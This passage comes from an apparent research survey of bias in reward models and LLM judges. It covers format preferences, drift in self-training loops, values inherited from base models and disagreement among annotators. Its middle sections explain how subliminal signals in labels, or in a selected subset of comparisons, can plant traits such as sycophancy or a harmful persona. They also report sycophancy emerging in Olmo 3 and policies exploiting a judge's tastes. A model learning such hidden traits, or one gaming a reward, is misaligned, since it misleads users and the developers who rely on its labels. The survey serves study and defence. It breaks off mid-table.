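Removing one taste can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested a reward model called FsfairX and a version that other researchers had retrained to remove several biases. The original preferred an answer with a list over the same answer without one 68.5% of the time, and the retrained version did so 84% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar effect in a policy. When they penalized length in the reward during training, the answers became shorter as intended, but the policy also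 became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published repairs, and none came with enough evidence to rule out that it had replaced one problem with another.

### How little biased data is enough?

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much biased data it takes to create a taste for a format. They removed every pair containing the format from a set of UltraFeedback comparisons, then added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had it.

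| Biased pairs added | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full set had 71,600 pairs before this filtering, so 0.70% is at most about 500 pairs and 0.14% is at most about 100. Policies trained with biased reward models wrote more bold text and lists.

The percentages make reward models look more fragile than they probably are. The researchers had removed every other example of the format, so the added pairs were the only evidence about it, and all of them favoured it. They had also made the test pairs in the same way as the added ones. Ordinary data would include thousands of comparisons in which the plainer answer wins, and these would counteract the added pairs. A developer should therefore check what share of the pairs that differ in a feature favour it,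 because the pairs favouring it can be a misleadingly small share of the whole dataset. Rare features are the most exposed to a generator's tastes, because the generator can easily supply all the evidence about them.

### How biased are model judges?

In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, and the versions with emojis and with a link 87% each. Later judges do better. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reward models and 11 judges that write out their verdicts on 12 kinds of bias. It counts overlooking a wrong square root as an error, and reserves "bias" for cases such as a judge changing its verdict because the wrong answer cites an authority.

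For most of the biases, a Google model edited human-labelled pairs, adding the tempting feature to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. As judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo then got 35% of its previously correct verdicts wrong, OpenAI's o4-mini 12% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 10%. The rate was 42% for Prometheus, a model fine-tuned specifically for judging. Length was still a problem for o4-mini, which changed 30.5% of its correct verdicts.

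Some of these changes reflect instability rather than bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of about 2% of all pairs. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which shows a clear bias. However, the researchers discarded rewritten pairs on which a strong Google model no longer agreed with the human label, which may have removed some of the most persuasive examples. The strongest judges available now are also newer than any in the test.

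The reward models' accuracy was a poor predictor of their bias. Two models built on Llama 3.1 8B were both about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but one changed 23% of its correct verdicts and the other, Skywork-Reward-V2, changed only 11%. An older Skywork model with the same base model changed 21%, so the newer one's large, partly human-guided training dataset may have helped.

A fixed list of biases will also miss some. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an automated search that found more candidates, including biases towards "educational value" and "actionable information". These are harder to classify than emojis, because people often want an answer to be educational. Only human judgments can show where a judge begins to value such a quality too much.

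### When the policy learns from its own labels

In self-rewarding training, a small preference can compound. In the earlier example, where each round squares the odds between two answers, a 60% preference for one answer grows to 84% after two rounds and 96% after three, without any new information about which answer is better.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves, under its assumptions, that a single round of self-rewarding training can easily fail if the initial model is poor, but that the initial model's influence fades over several rounds. The early rounds stabilise the model by rewarding answers it is already confident in, without fitting it to any outside preference. The theorem therefore explains how training can become reliable, but it doesn't show that people would like the result.

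In practice, the gains often run out. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) report that improvements in models of about 7 billion parameters may shrink after several rounds, and suspect that accumulating labelling bias is the cause. The labeller has to pick one answer even when two are equally good, and the next model learns that arbitrary choice as a real difference. As a remedy, they also rank the answers with the previous round's model and soften the labels when the two rankings disagree. This should reduce arbitrary choices, but it would not catch a model that prefers longer answers in every round.

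Saturation doesn't prove bias, however. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) notes that repeated DPO tends to level off with human labels too. One reason is that the policy already solves the easy problems and can't solve the hardest ones, so fewer useful comparisons remain.

*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether repeated finetuning amplifies a model's traits. The researchers gave models traits such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, then trained successive versions on earlier versions' outputs. When the models only imitated text, the traits usually persisted or faded. In experiments with free-form documents, only 12 of 270 trials showed amplification. With DPO, the researchers always marked the latest model's answer as better than the initial model's and continued training from the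 latest model each time, and the traits grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. When they restarted from the initial model in every round, amplification mostly disappeared.

This setup exaggerates the danger, because no judge could reject answers that were stranger. It still shows that preference training can amplify a trait when the label always favours the newer model, and that both carrying the weights forward and reusing the data matter.

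Collecting new labels each round doesn't necessarily stop retraining from reinforcing a reward model's errors. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study what happens when developers retrain the reward model on a policy's answers. The policy finds answers that the reward model overrates, and these then fill the next training set. The feedback in their simulations came from the true objective, but retraining could still reinforce the errors, especially when the reward model was too simple to represent that objective. They propose penalising the policy for answers that would push the next reward model towards overrating them.

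### What human data does to the loop

A simpler kind of loop leaves out the reward model. In each round a model writes several answers, a judge picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. Suppose the model writes pairs, a share p of its answers are concise, and the judge picks the concise answer from a mixed pair with probability a. The next model's share of concise answers is

p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

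If half of the answers start out concise and the judge matches people (a = 0.6), the concise share rises to 55% after one round and 89% after ten. With the labeller that favours length (a = 0.35), it falls to 43% after one round and 4% after ten. The biased labeller moves the answers away from what most people prefer, but even accurate human choices turn a mild majority preference into near-uniformity.

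Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). If the model trains only on its own selected outputs, the average reward rises to the highest level available at the start, and the variation in reward disappears. Their experiment with small images shows how selection can also favour an unintended feature. They selected images that a classifier recognised confidently, regardless of which of ten classes the images belonged to. Some classes still grew at the expense of others because the classifier was more confident about them.

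Mixing in real data limits the movement. Let K be the number of candidates in each choice and λ the ratio of generated to reference data. If the loop starts at the reference distribution and λ is below 1/(K − 1), the model's distance from that distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1)).

The condition requires generated data to make up less than 1/K of the total, so with pairs, more than half must come from the reference. In the example above, if one third of each round's data is generated and the reference is half concise, the concise share settles at about 52% with the human judge and 46% with the biased one.

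Reference data therefore keeps the loop from drifting but does not correct the judge. It must also be human-written to keep the model near human writing, because the same theorem holds when the reference data comes from an earlier model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) summarises other evidence that fresh real data in each round stabilises training. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the theory to judges who disagree with one another.

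People's tastes may also move towards what they see. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) add this to the loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In their image experiment, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats had the same effect for cats. When 90% of the data was real, the shares of all ten classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

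They prove that the loop has a single stable outcome if the generated share η satisfies

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ),

where τ measures how sharply people choose. This is very strict. Even if the strongest possible preference were 60 to 40, generated data would have to stay below about 8%. The image experiment used a much larger τ, for which the condition would allow practically no generated data, yet a 10% share caused no trouble. The theorem gives a safe limit but doesn't locate the point at which drift begins.

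Which human data developers add matters as well as how much. When half of the data was real and spread evenly over the classes, four classes that the researchers wanted to protect fell to between 6% and 8% of the output. When only a third was real but it was concentrated on what the loop would otherwise lose, all four stayed above 8%.

### What raises or lowers drift

Using one model as both writer and labeller raises the risk, because the model supplies a feature and then rewards it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that a reward trained on AI feedback inherits the labeller's blind spots and that a policy can learn to give answers the judge favours. Using different models for the two roles helps only if their tastes differ, and models from different companies can share a taste. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, judges from three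 companies chose the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Vague criteria leave more room for such tastes. GPT-4 gave a general preference when labelling AlpacaEval, but scored four named qualities when labelling UltraFeedback. In AlpacaEval, bold text appeared in 43% of preferred answers and 17% of the others. In UltraFeedback, the figures were 3.2% and 2.6%. The answers differed between the datasets, so the criteria may not explain the whole contrast. But when Zhang and colleagues tested a model trained on UltraFeedback, it didn't favour bold text or lists either. It did favour exclamation marks, although these were slightly rarer in UltraFeedback's preferred answers, so specific criteria don't prevent every odd taste.

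Narrow prompts make it harder for the reward model to distinguish a feature from quality. If every prompt asks for instructions, numbered steps will usually appear in the better answers. Adding requests for condolence letters would give the reward model examples of good answers without numbered steps. New prompts also keep repeated training productive. In the pseudo-feedback experiments, which involved mathematics, introducing unseen problems each round brought consistent improvement, though this is only indirect evidence about drift.

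Adding rounds of selection has much the same effect as optimising more strongly. Ferbach and colleagues show that when each choice has very many candidates, t rounds of selection are equivalent to one run of RLHF with β = 1/t, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the initial model. Optimisation multiplies the odds between two answers by e^(gap/β). For the labeller that prefers the longer answer 65% of the time, the gap is 0.62. If the initial model writes both kinds equally often, the optimised model writes about 1.9 long answers for every concise one at β = 1, and about 490 at β = 0.1.

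## Can bias enter without being visible in the comparisons?

A developer can detect a bias toward long answers by measuring their length, but such measurements would miss some other biases. These may come from the pretrained network the reward model is built on, and so not be in the comparisons. Or they may be spread so thinly over thousands of comparisons that nobody reading them one at a time would notice.

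### Values inherited from the starting model

Christian and colleagues followed up an odd result from a 2025 "exhaustive token search", in which researchers ask a reward model a question and have it score every token in its vocabulary (each word or fragment of a word) as a possible answer. The question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and one built on Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

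A broader test used a dictionary from psychology that sorts words into agency, which covers individual goals ("success", "capability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("friends", "love"). Ten leading reward models scored nouns from the dictionary as answers to 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. For the best thing, Llama-based models leaned further towards agency and Gemma-based ones further towards communion. The pattern reversed for the worst thing, so the models weren't just favouring familiar words.

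The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.40 to 0.43, so the group averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If both groups follow bell curves, a random score from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favored communion over agency, but Llama-based models did so less strongly. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3.

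The results for other moral concerns are harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based ones did, both as the best thing and as the worst. That could mean only that they rate such words as likely answers to either question.

The leaning towards agency or communion was already present in the language models' own probabilities, even before instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also asked what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. As in DPO, the answer depends on the log ratio of the two models' probabilities, p for Gemma and q for Llama. They weighted it to keep out tokens that neither model would use:

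score = ½(p + q) × log(q/p).

A token whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.6 scores 0.44, while one that rises from 0.000001 to 0.0001 scores only 0.0002, even though its probability increases by a much larger factor. "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

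### How much preference data removes an inherited leaning?

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 Skywork comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. When they trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another collection, more data left a smaller gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000. A developer with only a thousand human comparisons, as in the experiments on latent synthesis, would have far fewer.

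In an exploratory test, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned even more towards communion than the one built on Gemma, and its gap with the others didn't close even after 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved part of the original language model.

A value bias can therefore come from the starting model rather than the writer or labeller, and inspecting the comparisons wouldn't reveal it. Human labels don't necessarily remove it. A label changes the scores of the two answers compared and of answers that the network treats as similar. If no comparison bears on freedom and love, training is unlikely to change how the starting model ranks them. These experiments didn't test human labels separately, and models supplied most of Skywork's labels, but training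 uses the same loss function whoever did the labelling. A labelling model from the same family as the starting model might share its bias, and would then be unlikely to correct it.

We don't know how much this matters for ordinary answers. Preference datasets contain few one-word replies, so the starting model may have the most influence on these. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that short answers limit the questions they could ask and that they trained only small models themselves, although they saw the same difference in published reward models of up to 27 billion parameters. They also didn't ask people to rank the words. The two families disagree, so they can't both match the same human ranking, but we can't tell from these results which is closer to it.

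### Labels on meaningless text

Research on subliminal learning suggests that labels can also carry a trait unrelated to the text they are attached to. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell a language model that it loves owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything else, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. The copy often becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, although it was trained only on numbers.

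Syla and Li's lecture notes, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026), explain this kind of hidden bias as many weak correlations adding up. Suppose each example pushes the model towards a preference for owls by 0.02 on average, along with a random push of about 1 in either direction. After 100 examples, the pushes towards owls add up to 2 and the random ones to about 10. After 100,000 examples, the totals are 2,000 and about 316. The preference is then obvious in the trained model, though any single example looks like noise.

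In those experiments, the biased model wrote the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a biased labeller could have the same effect on text from a neutral writer. They used two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. The neutral copy, the student, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. The other copy, told to love a particular animal, marked one sequence as preferred and one as rejected. The researchers then trained the student on these pairs with DPO and asked it multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal. They also trained one student on the same pairs with the labels reversed, and a control student on labels from a labeller with no favourite animal.

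The table shows the change in the student's preference for the animal relative to the control, apparently in percentage points.

| Judge's favourite | Judge's labels | Reversed labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 |

The cleanest evidence comes from comparing the student trained on the judge's labels with the one trained on the reversed labels, because both saw the same sequences. The student trained on the judge's labels had the stronger preference on 96% of questions for the lion, but on 52% for the panda, which is consistent with chance. The control is a less clean comparison because its judge preferred the sequences it found most probable, which could have its own effects.

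Each comparison could carry up to 4.3 bits, because the judge picked a winner and a loser from five sequences, which can be done in 20 ways. Magistrali and colleagues describe each comparison as transmitting a single bit, which leaves out the judge's choice of which two sequences to compare.

The researchers also derived the judge's labels from its internal probabilities, after subtracting those of an unbiased judge, rather than asking it for verdicts as usual. When they did ask it to name the better of two sequences, the effect became unreliable. When only instructions biased the judge, the student trained on its labels had the weaker preference for the cat on every question, and for the lion on 88% of them. Such a consistent reversal suggests that the labels still affected the student, but in the opposite direction to the judge's stated preference, though Magistrali and colleagues see the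 result as a sign of robustness.

A second round of labelling and training increased the bias when the student imitated the preferred sequences, but reduced it when the student used DPO.

### Scores from a biased judge

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a judge that scores answers during reinforcement learning. A small student model wrote eight lists at a time, each made up of invented words or numbers, and training reinforced the lists that scored above their group's average. Each list's score was the probability the judge assigned to it, not a rating of its quality. The student never saw anything the judge wrote.

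Such training changes a student in many ways unrelated to animals, so Kim and Choi paired each run with another that had the same starting point but a judge with a different favourite animal. They tried 48 combinations of student, type of list, method of biasing the judge and pair of animals, and excluded two because the student produced too many invalid lists. They found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46 at a 5% false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 is probably a false alarm.

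The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the paired runs. Kim and Choi sampled the answers a user would see in 12 combinations and found a change in only two, and even that result was weak after correcting for the number of tests.

The evidence that the judge caused the shifts is stronger. In two combinations, Kim and Choi trained on the average of both judges' scores for every list. This removed only the difference between the judges, and the transfer disappeared even though the student changed as much overall.

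To a first approximation, the change in the student's preference during one training step is

η Σ A(c) k(c),

where the sum runs over the lists c. A(c) is the list's standardised score, k(c) measures how much reinforcing the list also strengthens the preference for the animal, and η is the learning rate. A judge's bias has an effect only if it favours lists for which k is positive. With invented words, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal's name in the judge's instructions made it favour larger or smaller ones.

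The student may not have been learning the judge's attitude from these cues. Telling the judge that it hated the animal left its preference for certain numbers mostly unchanged. Kim and Choi also retrained six combinations with different instructions. The student shifted towards the animal in five of them when the judge was told it loved the animal, in three when it was told it hated the animal, and in two when it was told it had only read about the animal. Much of the effect seems to come from the animal's name being in the instructions.

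The experiments also included judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, preferences that are closer to human values than a favourite animal is. By the end of training, six of the 12 combinations showed transfer, but in two of those the student moved away from the judge's preference. A judge that liked harshness made the Qwen student more likely to describe itself as harsh. Where the student's implied choices shifted towards the judge's preference, they did so by at most about one percentage point.

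Neither study trained a separate reward model. Magistrali and colleagues used the implicit reward model in DPO, and Kim and Choi used the judge's scores directly. A separate reward model would probably learn the same cues if it could detect them in the text, but this has not been tested.

### Choosing which comparisons to keep

A developer can introduce a trait just by selecting from existing comparisons, without writing an answer or changing a label. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) introduced logit-linear selection, in which a language model identifies comparisons whose preferred answers lean slightly towards a chosen trait. Most of these comparisons have no apparent connection with the trait. The researchers also removed examples directly related to it, then trained models on the rest.

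The trained models mentioned a particular animal, replied in a language absent from the data, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. In one example from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), a user asks for budgeting advice and the model warns about "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills.

The effects also carried over to other model families. Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this by treating each answer as a direction in a space of possible behaviours, much as Young does for values. If different models represent answers similarly, comparisons that push one model towards a trait will push others towards it too.

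In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) repeated the experiment with sycophancy and with a persona that wants to harm people. They used a small OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 comparisons, then trained that model and four others on them. In each case, the trait became stronger than it was in the original model or after training on a random selection.

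This weakens a natural defence of human data, because every label in a selected subset could be a person's considered judgment and the subset could still teach something those people never endorsed. Ordinary curation also selects comparisons. The SynPref-40M team filtered for agreement about which answer was better, not for a trait, and there is no evidence that this had a hidden effect. But a filter with a consistent bias could select for a trait in much the same way without anyone intending it.

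### What strengthens or weakens transfer?

Feng and colleagues found that restricting how far training can change a model can strengthen hidden effects, though we might expect it to limit them. They trained student models on about 26,000 number sequences generated by a model with a preference for cats. With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation, which limits training to a few directions of change, it did so 87% of the time. Penalising large changes also strengthened transfer, as did adding more unique examples, but repeating the same examples did not.

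For selected comparisons, a larger β in DPO strengthened transfer, and a small β produced none. This creates a trade-off, because a larger β also limits how far a policy can exploit a visible bias, such as a preference for longer responses. Feng and colleagues suspect that restricted training favours simple ways to fit the data, and that adopting the hidden trait is one of them. The results for selected comparisons are less settled, however. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, low-rank adaptation transferred more than full fine-tuning, while *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that transfer grew as the adaptation became less restricted.

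How closely the models are related matters most when the text is meaningless. Subliminal learning from numbers is strongest when teacher and student share a base model. Kim and Choi found no transfer in any combination where the judge came from the other model family, and none with larger judges, even from the student's own family. These judges still had detectable biases, but they favoured different lists, which didn't push the student towards the animal.

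Bias passes between model families more easily through ordinary text, perhaps because the text's meaning is shared. Feng and colleagues discuss a version of the experiment in which the biased model answers everyday instructions and a filter removes references to its favourite subject. The bias still transfers between different models, but follow-up work found subtle traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify. Some supposedly hidden signals may therefore be visible to a careful reader.

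*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transfer in eight further kinds of task, and cites evidence that training and test prompts must share some context. So a trait that doesn't appear in one test might appear in another. A student's failure to acquire a trait also doesn't show that the data is free of it, since Hu and colleagues recovered the trait from some datasets that had barely changed the student.

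### Has this happened in ordinary pipelines?

Christian and colleagues found inherited leanings in released reward models. The evidence for hidden signals in preference data is much more artificial, because nearly all the experiments used data built to carry a trait. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work.

The closest case to ordinary practice is Olmo 3, whose preference data includes pairs in which a larger model's answer always beats a smaller one's. Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy emerged during preference training although the data was neutral, and they describe it as a transfer from the teacher model. This fits the formula for what such pairs teach, since the reward measures how typical an answer is of the preferred model. If that model is more likely to agree with users, its answers to unrelated questions may contain faint signs of the same tendency.

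Blank and colleagues filtered out up to 60,000 comparisons that a probe had linked to sycophancy, but this had only a weak effect, even though the same method worked for other behaviours. The problem wasn't specific to DPO, since six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy.

Logit-linear selection made models more sycophantic when applied to a general preference dataset, but it made no meaningful difference on the Olmo pairs. One possible reason is that the same two models wrote all of the Olmo pairs, so nearly every comparison already had the same bias. If so, a developer couldn't remove the sycophancy by finding and deleting a bad subset of the data. Reducing it would require using different models to write the responses or a different rule for choosing the winner.

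## Whose values survive when a model does the labelling?

Some prompts have no answer that everyone would prefer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. A reward model gives each reply a single score, so it can't rank the two replies as both groups would, even if people supplied every label. A model labeller makes this worse because it tends to favour the same kind of reply consistently where people would disagree.

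### Two groups, one score

Suppose 60% of people always prefer the secular reply and 40% always prefer the religious one. A reward model fitted to their votes scores the secular reply 0.41 higher. That gap correctly predicts the 60% share, but you can't tell from it that there are two groups.

If a model labels every comparison and always gives the majority's verdict, widening the reward gap between the two replies always lowers the loss. No finite gap fits best, so the result depends on when training stops. The table shows results for training that stops at a gap of 4.6, with a policy that starts out writing both replies equally often. A smaller β means stronger optimisation.

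| | Fitted to people's votes | Fitted to the majority labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted share who prefer the secular reply | 60% | 99% |
| Accuracy on individual people's choices | 60% | 60% |
| Average loss on those choices | 0.67 | 1.85 |
| Secular replies from the policy, β = 1 | 60% | 99% |
| Secular replies from the policy, β = 0.1 | 98% | nearly 100% |

The two reward models rank the replies the same way, so they get the same score on a benchmark that counts correct choices. Their losses differ because the loss also penalises misplaced confidence. But using human votes protects the minority only when optimisation is weak. At β = 0.1, optimising against either reward model leads to secular replies for nearly everyone.

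That outcome isn't obviously wrong. If the policy has no information about which group a user belongs to, a 60–40 mix gives only 52% of people the reply they prefer, while giving everyone secular replies satisfies 60%. But the minority's chance of getting its preferred reply drops from 40% to zero. Xu, Santosh T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, propose measuring this loss as "minority regret", meaning how much worse off a minority is than it would be with a model fitted to its own preferences.

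### Disagreement in real comparisons

Disagreement of this kind is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. Annotators clearly disagreed about the winner on 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2. In the samples the researchers read closely, the most common cause was differing views on how long or detailed an answer should be. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

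In ordinary reward models, a small score gap between two responses did not indicate that people disagreed about them. On MultiPref, a contested pair had a smaller gap than a pair people agreed on only 46% of the time when the model was trained on majority labels, and 44% when it was trained on every individual label. Guessing would give 50%. Training on individual votes shrinks the gap on contested pairs the model has seen, but on new pairs it has to predict disagreement from the text alone.

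A language model judge did no better. It could declare a tie, but it named a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that divided people and 73% of those on which they agreed. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A labeller can therefore turn a split among people into a consistent preference for one policy, whether or not most people share it.

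### What do people want from AI?

PRISM, an early attempt to record such differences, collected 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Only one person judged each conversation, so the dataset can't show whether two people would disagree about the same answers.

PRISM's participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed all 1,500 descriptions. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and every other value in less than a quarter. Some participants took truthfulness to mean expert consensus, while others wanted claims that experts might reject. Of the 229 people who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, 65% wanted them and 23% did not. The descriptions averaged only 40 words, so they show what came to mind first.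 Many also set conditions that a label on a single pair of answers can't record, such as that an AI should not sound human unless the user asks.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between replies that the researchers had prepared to express different values, such as tradition versus secular reasoning, or security versus self-expression. Choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their replies fell on the secular and self-expressive side, and their range covered only 41% of participants' scores.

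A labeller can only reward replies that a model has written. The researchers tested the effect of this limit by telling GPT-4o which value to favour and having it label answers to PRISM's prompts. When the answers were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, policies trained on the labels hardly moved towards the chosen value. When a single model wrote four answers at once, instructed to make them represent diverse values, fine-tuned policies beat the original model about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o also judged these results, so they show that a policy can learn GPT-4o's version of a value, which may differ from how people who live by that value understand it.

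The team then used this way of writing answers to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can measure disagreement directly.

### Whose judgments do model judges match?

A model judge's agreement with "humans" depends partly on which humans the developers hired. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) took 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which two experts agreed with each other and two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Jha also ran three model judges on a sample of 2,500 MultiPref pairs. When Jha counted only verdicts that stayed the same after the two answers were swapped, all three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. With all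 verdicts included, the gap fell to between 2.2 and 4.3 points.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, had 23 open models rate the politeness, intimacy or offensiveness of short texts that 971 people had already rated on five-point scales. They then compared each model's distribution of ratings with each demographic group's, using a score of 1 for identical distributions and 0 for ratings at opposite ends of the scale. Instruction-tuned models scored 0.047 higher on average with White annotators than with Black annotators, a gap equivalent to moving about 19% of the ratings by one step. The models also matched college-educated annotators best, while scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01.

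Reward models can lean the other way on education. *Reward Model Perspectives* found that the seven older models it tested best matched the survey answers of people from the American South with less formal education. The survey questions covered social and political opinions rather than the tone of a text, so a correction that works for one kind of question may make the lean worse on another.

The way a judge uses a rating scale can also look like a cultural preference. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent multimodal models with five annotators from the United States and five from mainland China, all rating the same 626 images of food, clothing and buildings. On a five-point scale, the models' ratings differed from the American ones by 1.37 points on average and from the Chinese ones by 1.03. But the models hardly ever gave a 1 or a 2, which brought them closer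 to whichever group was more generous. The researchers had chosen many of the images because the two groups disagreed about them, and the Chinese annotators usually gave the higher ratings, so a different set of images could have reversed the result.

A judge's scale for political neutrality may also be off-centre. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), three judges gave a left-leaning answer an average of 50, a right-leaning one −62 and a balanced one 16. With only one balanced answer, we can't tell whether the judges scored it wrongly or it leaned slightly left.

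### Why can a model predict the crowd better than a person can?

However, a developer who wants labels that reflect the average view may do better with a fine-tuned model than with one annotator. For *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans which human values they saw expressed in 5,211 social media posts. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of 600 posts on which people agreed unusually closely. On new posts, the model missed the crowd's average by 0.76 points on a scale from 0 to 6, while individual people missed it by 1.11. The model's ratings also correlated more strongly with individuals' ratings (0.29) than those individuals' ratings did with each other (0.20). Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o's correlation with individuals was only 0.17.

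A labeller can predict people's answers better than they predict each other's without representing the population. In the example with two groups, the majority labeller agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two randomly chosen people agree only 52% of the time, yet the labeller never gives the minority's answer. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports a similar pattern for judgments of persuasiveness, where pairs of people agreed 56% of the time and a language model matched the majority 72% of the time. Correlations can also make a judge look better than it is, for a different reason. In *EuroExec* (2026), a DeepSeek model correlated more strongly with human raters than they did with each other, partly because it exaggerated the difference between the best and worst systems.

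A model can represent a population better if developers ask it for proportions instead of a verdict. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic. For a yes-or-no judgment, that percentage gives the full distribution of answers. One estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers. This is useful when labels are scarce, but it is still imprecise. If people split 60 to 40 on a comment, a percentage based on four answers would typically be off by about 24 points. Longer reasoning sometimes made the model's estimates worse, because it began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of predicting how people would react.

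### Noise or information?

Xu and colleagues describe how researchers long treated disagreement between annotators as noise, then began to use it as information. They argue that preserving it should be a goal in its own right. Using a consistent model labeller makes sense if disagreement is noise, as when some people miss a factual error. But it would erase most of the disagreements in MultiPref, which were about things like length and format.

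Developers who want to keep the disagreement can train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues modelled each answer's score as a bell curve with its own mean and variance. Their model predicted preferences as accurately as an ordinary one, and it ranked a divided MultiPref pair as more divided than an agreed one 62% of the time. It learned from several people's labels for each pair. Repeated verdicts from a single judge are a poor substitute, because they reflect the judge's own uncertainty. Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-tuned judges averaged only 0.27 on a scale from 0, where a model puts all its probability on one of the five ratings, to 1, where it spreads its probability evenly over them. Estimated percentages like those in Amin and colleagues' study are more promising, because a reward model can train on a label of 60% as easily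 as on one of 100%.

### Simulated annotators

Another approach is to fit the reward to a particular group or person. Developers could try to do this by telling the labelling model to answer as, say, a Black woman or a man with a college degree. Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether such profiles brought judges' answers closer to those of the real groups. The table shows their results for instruction-tuned judges on the offensiveness task, using a scale from 0 to 1.

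| Group | Group's difference from the average human rating | Change in the judges' ratings when given the profile |
|---|---|---|
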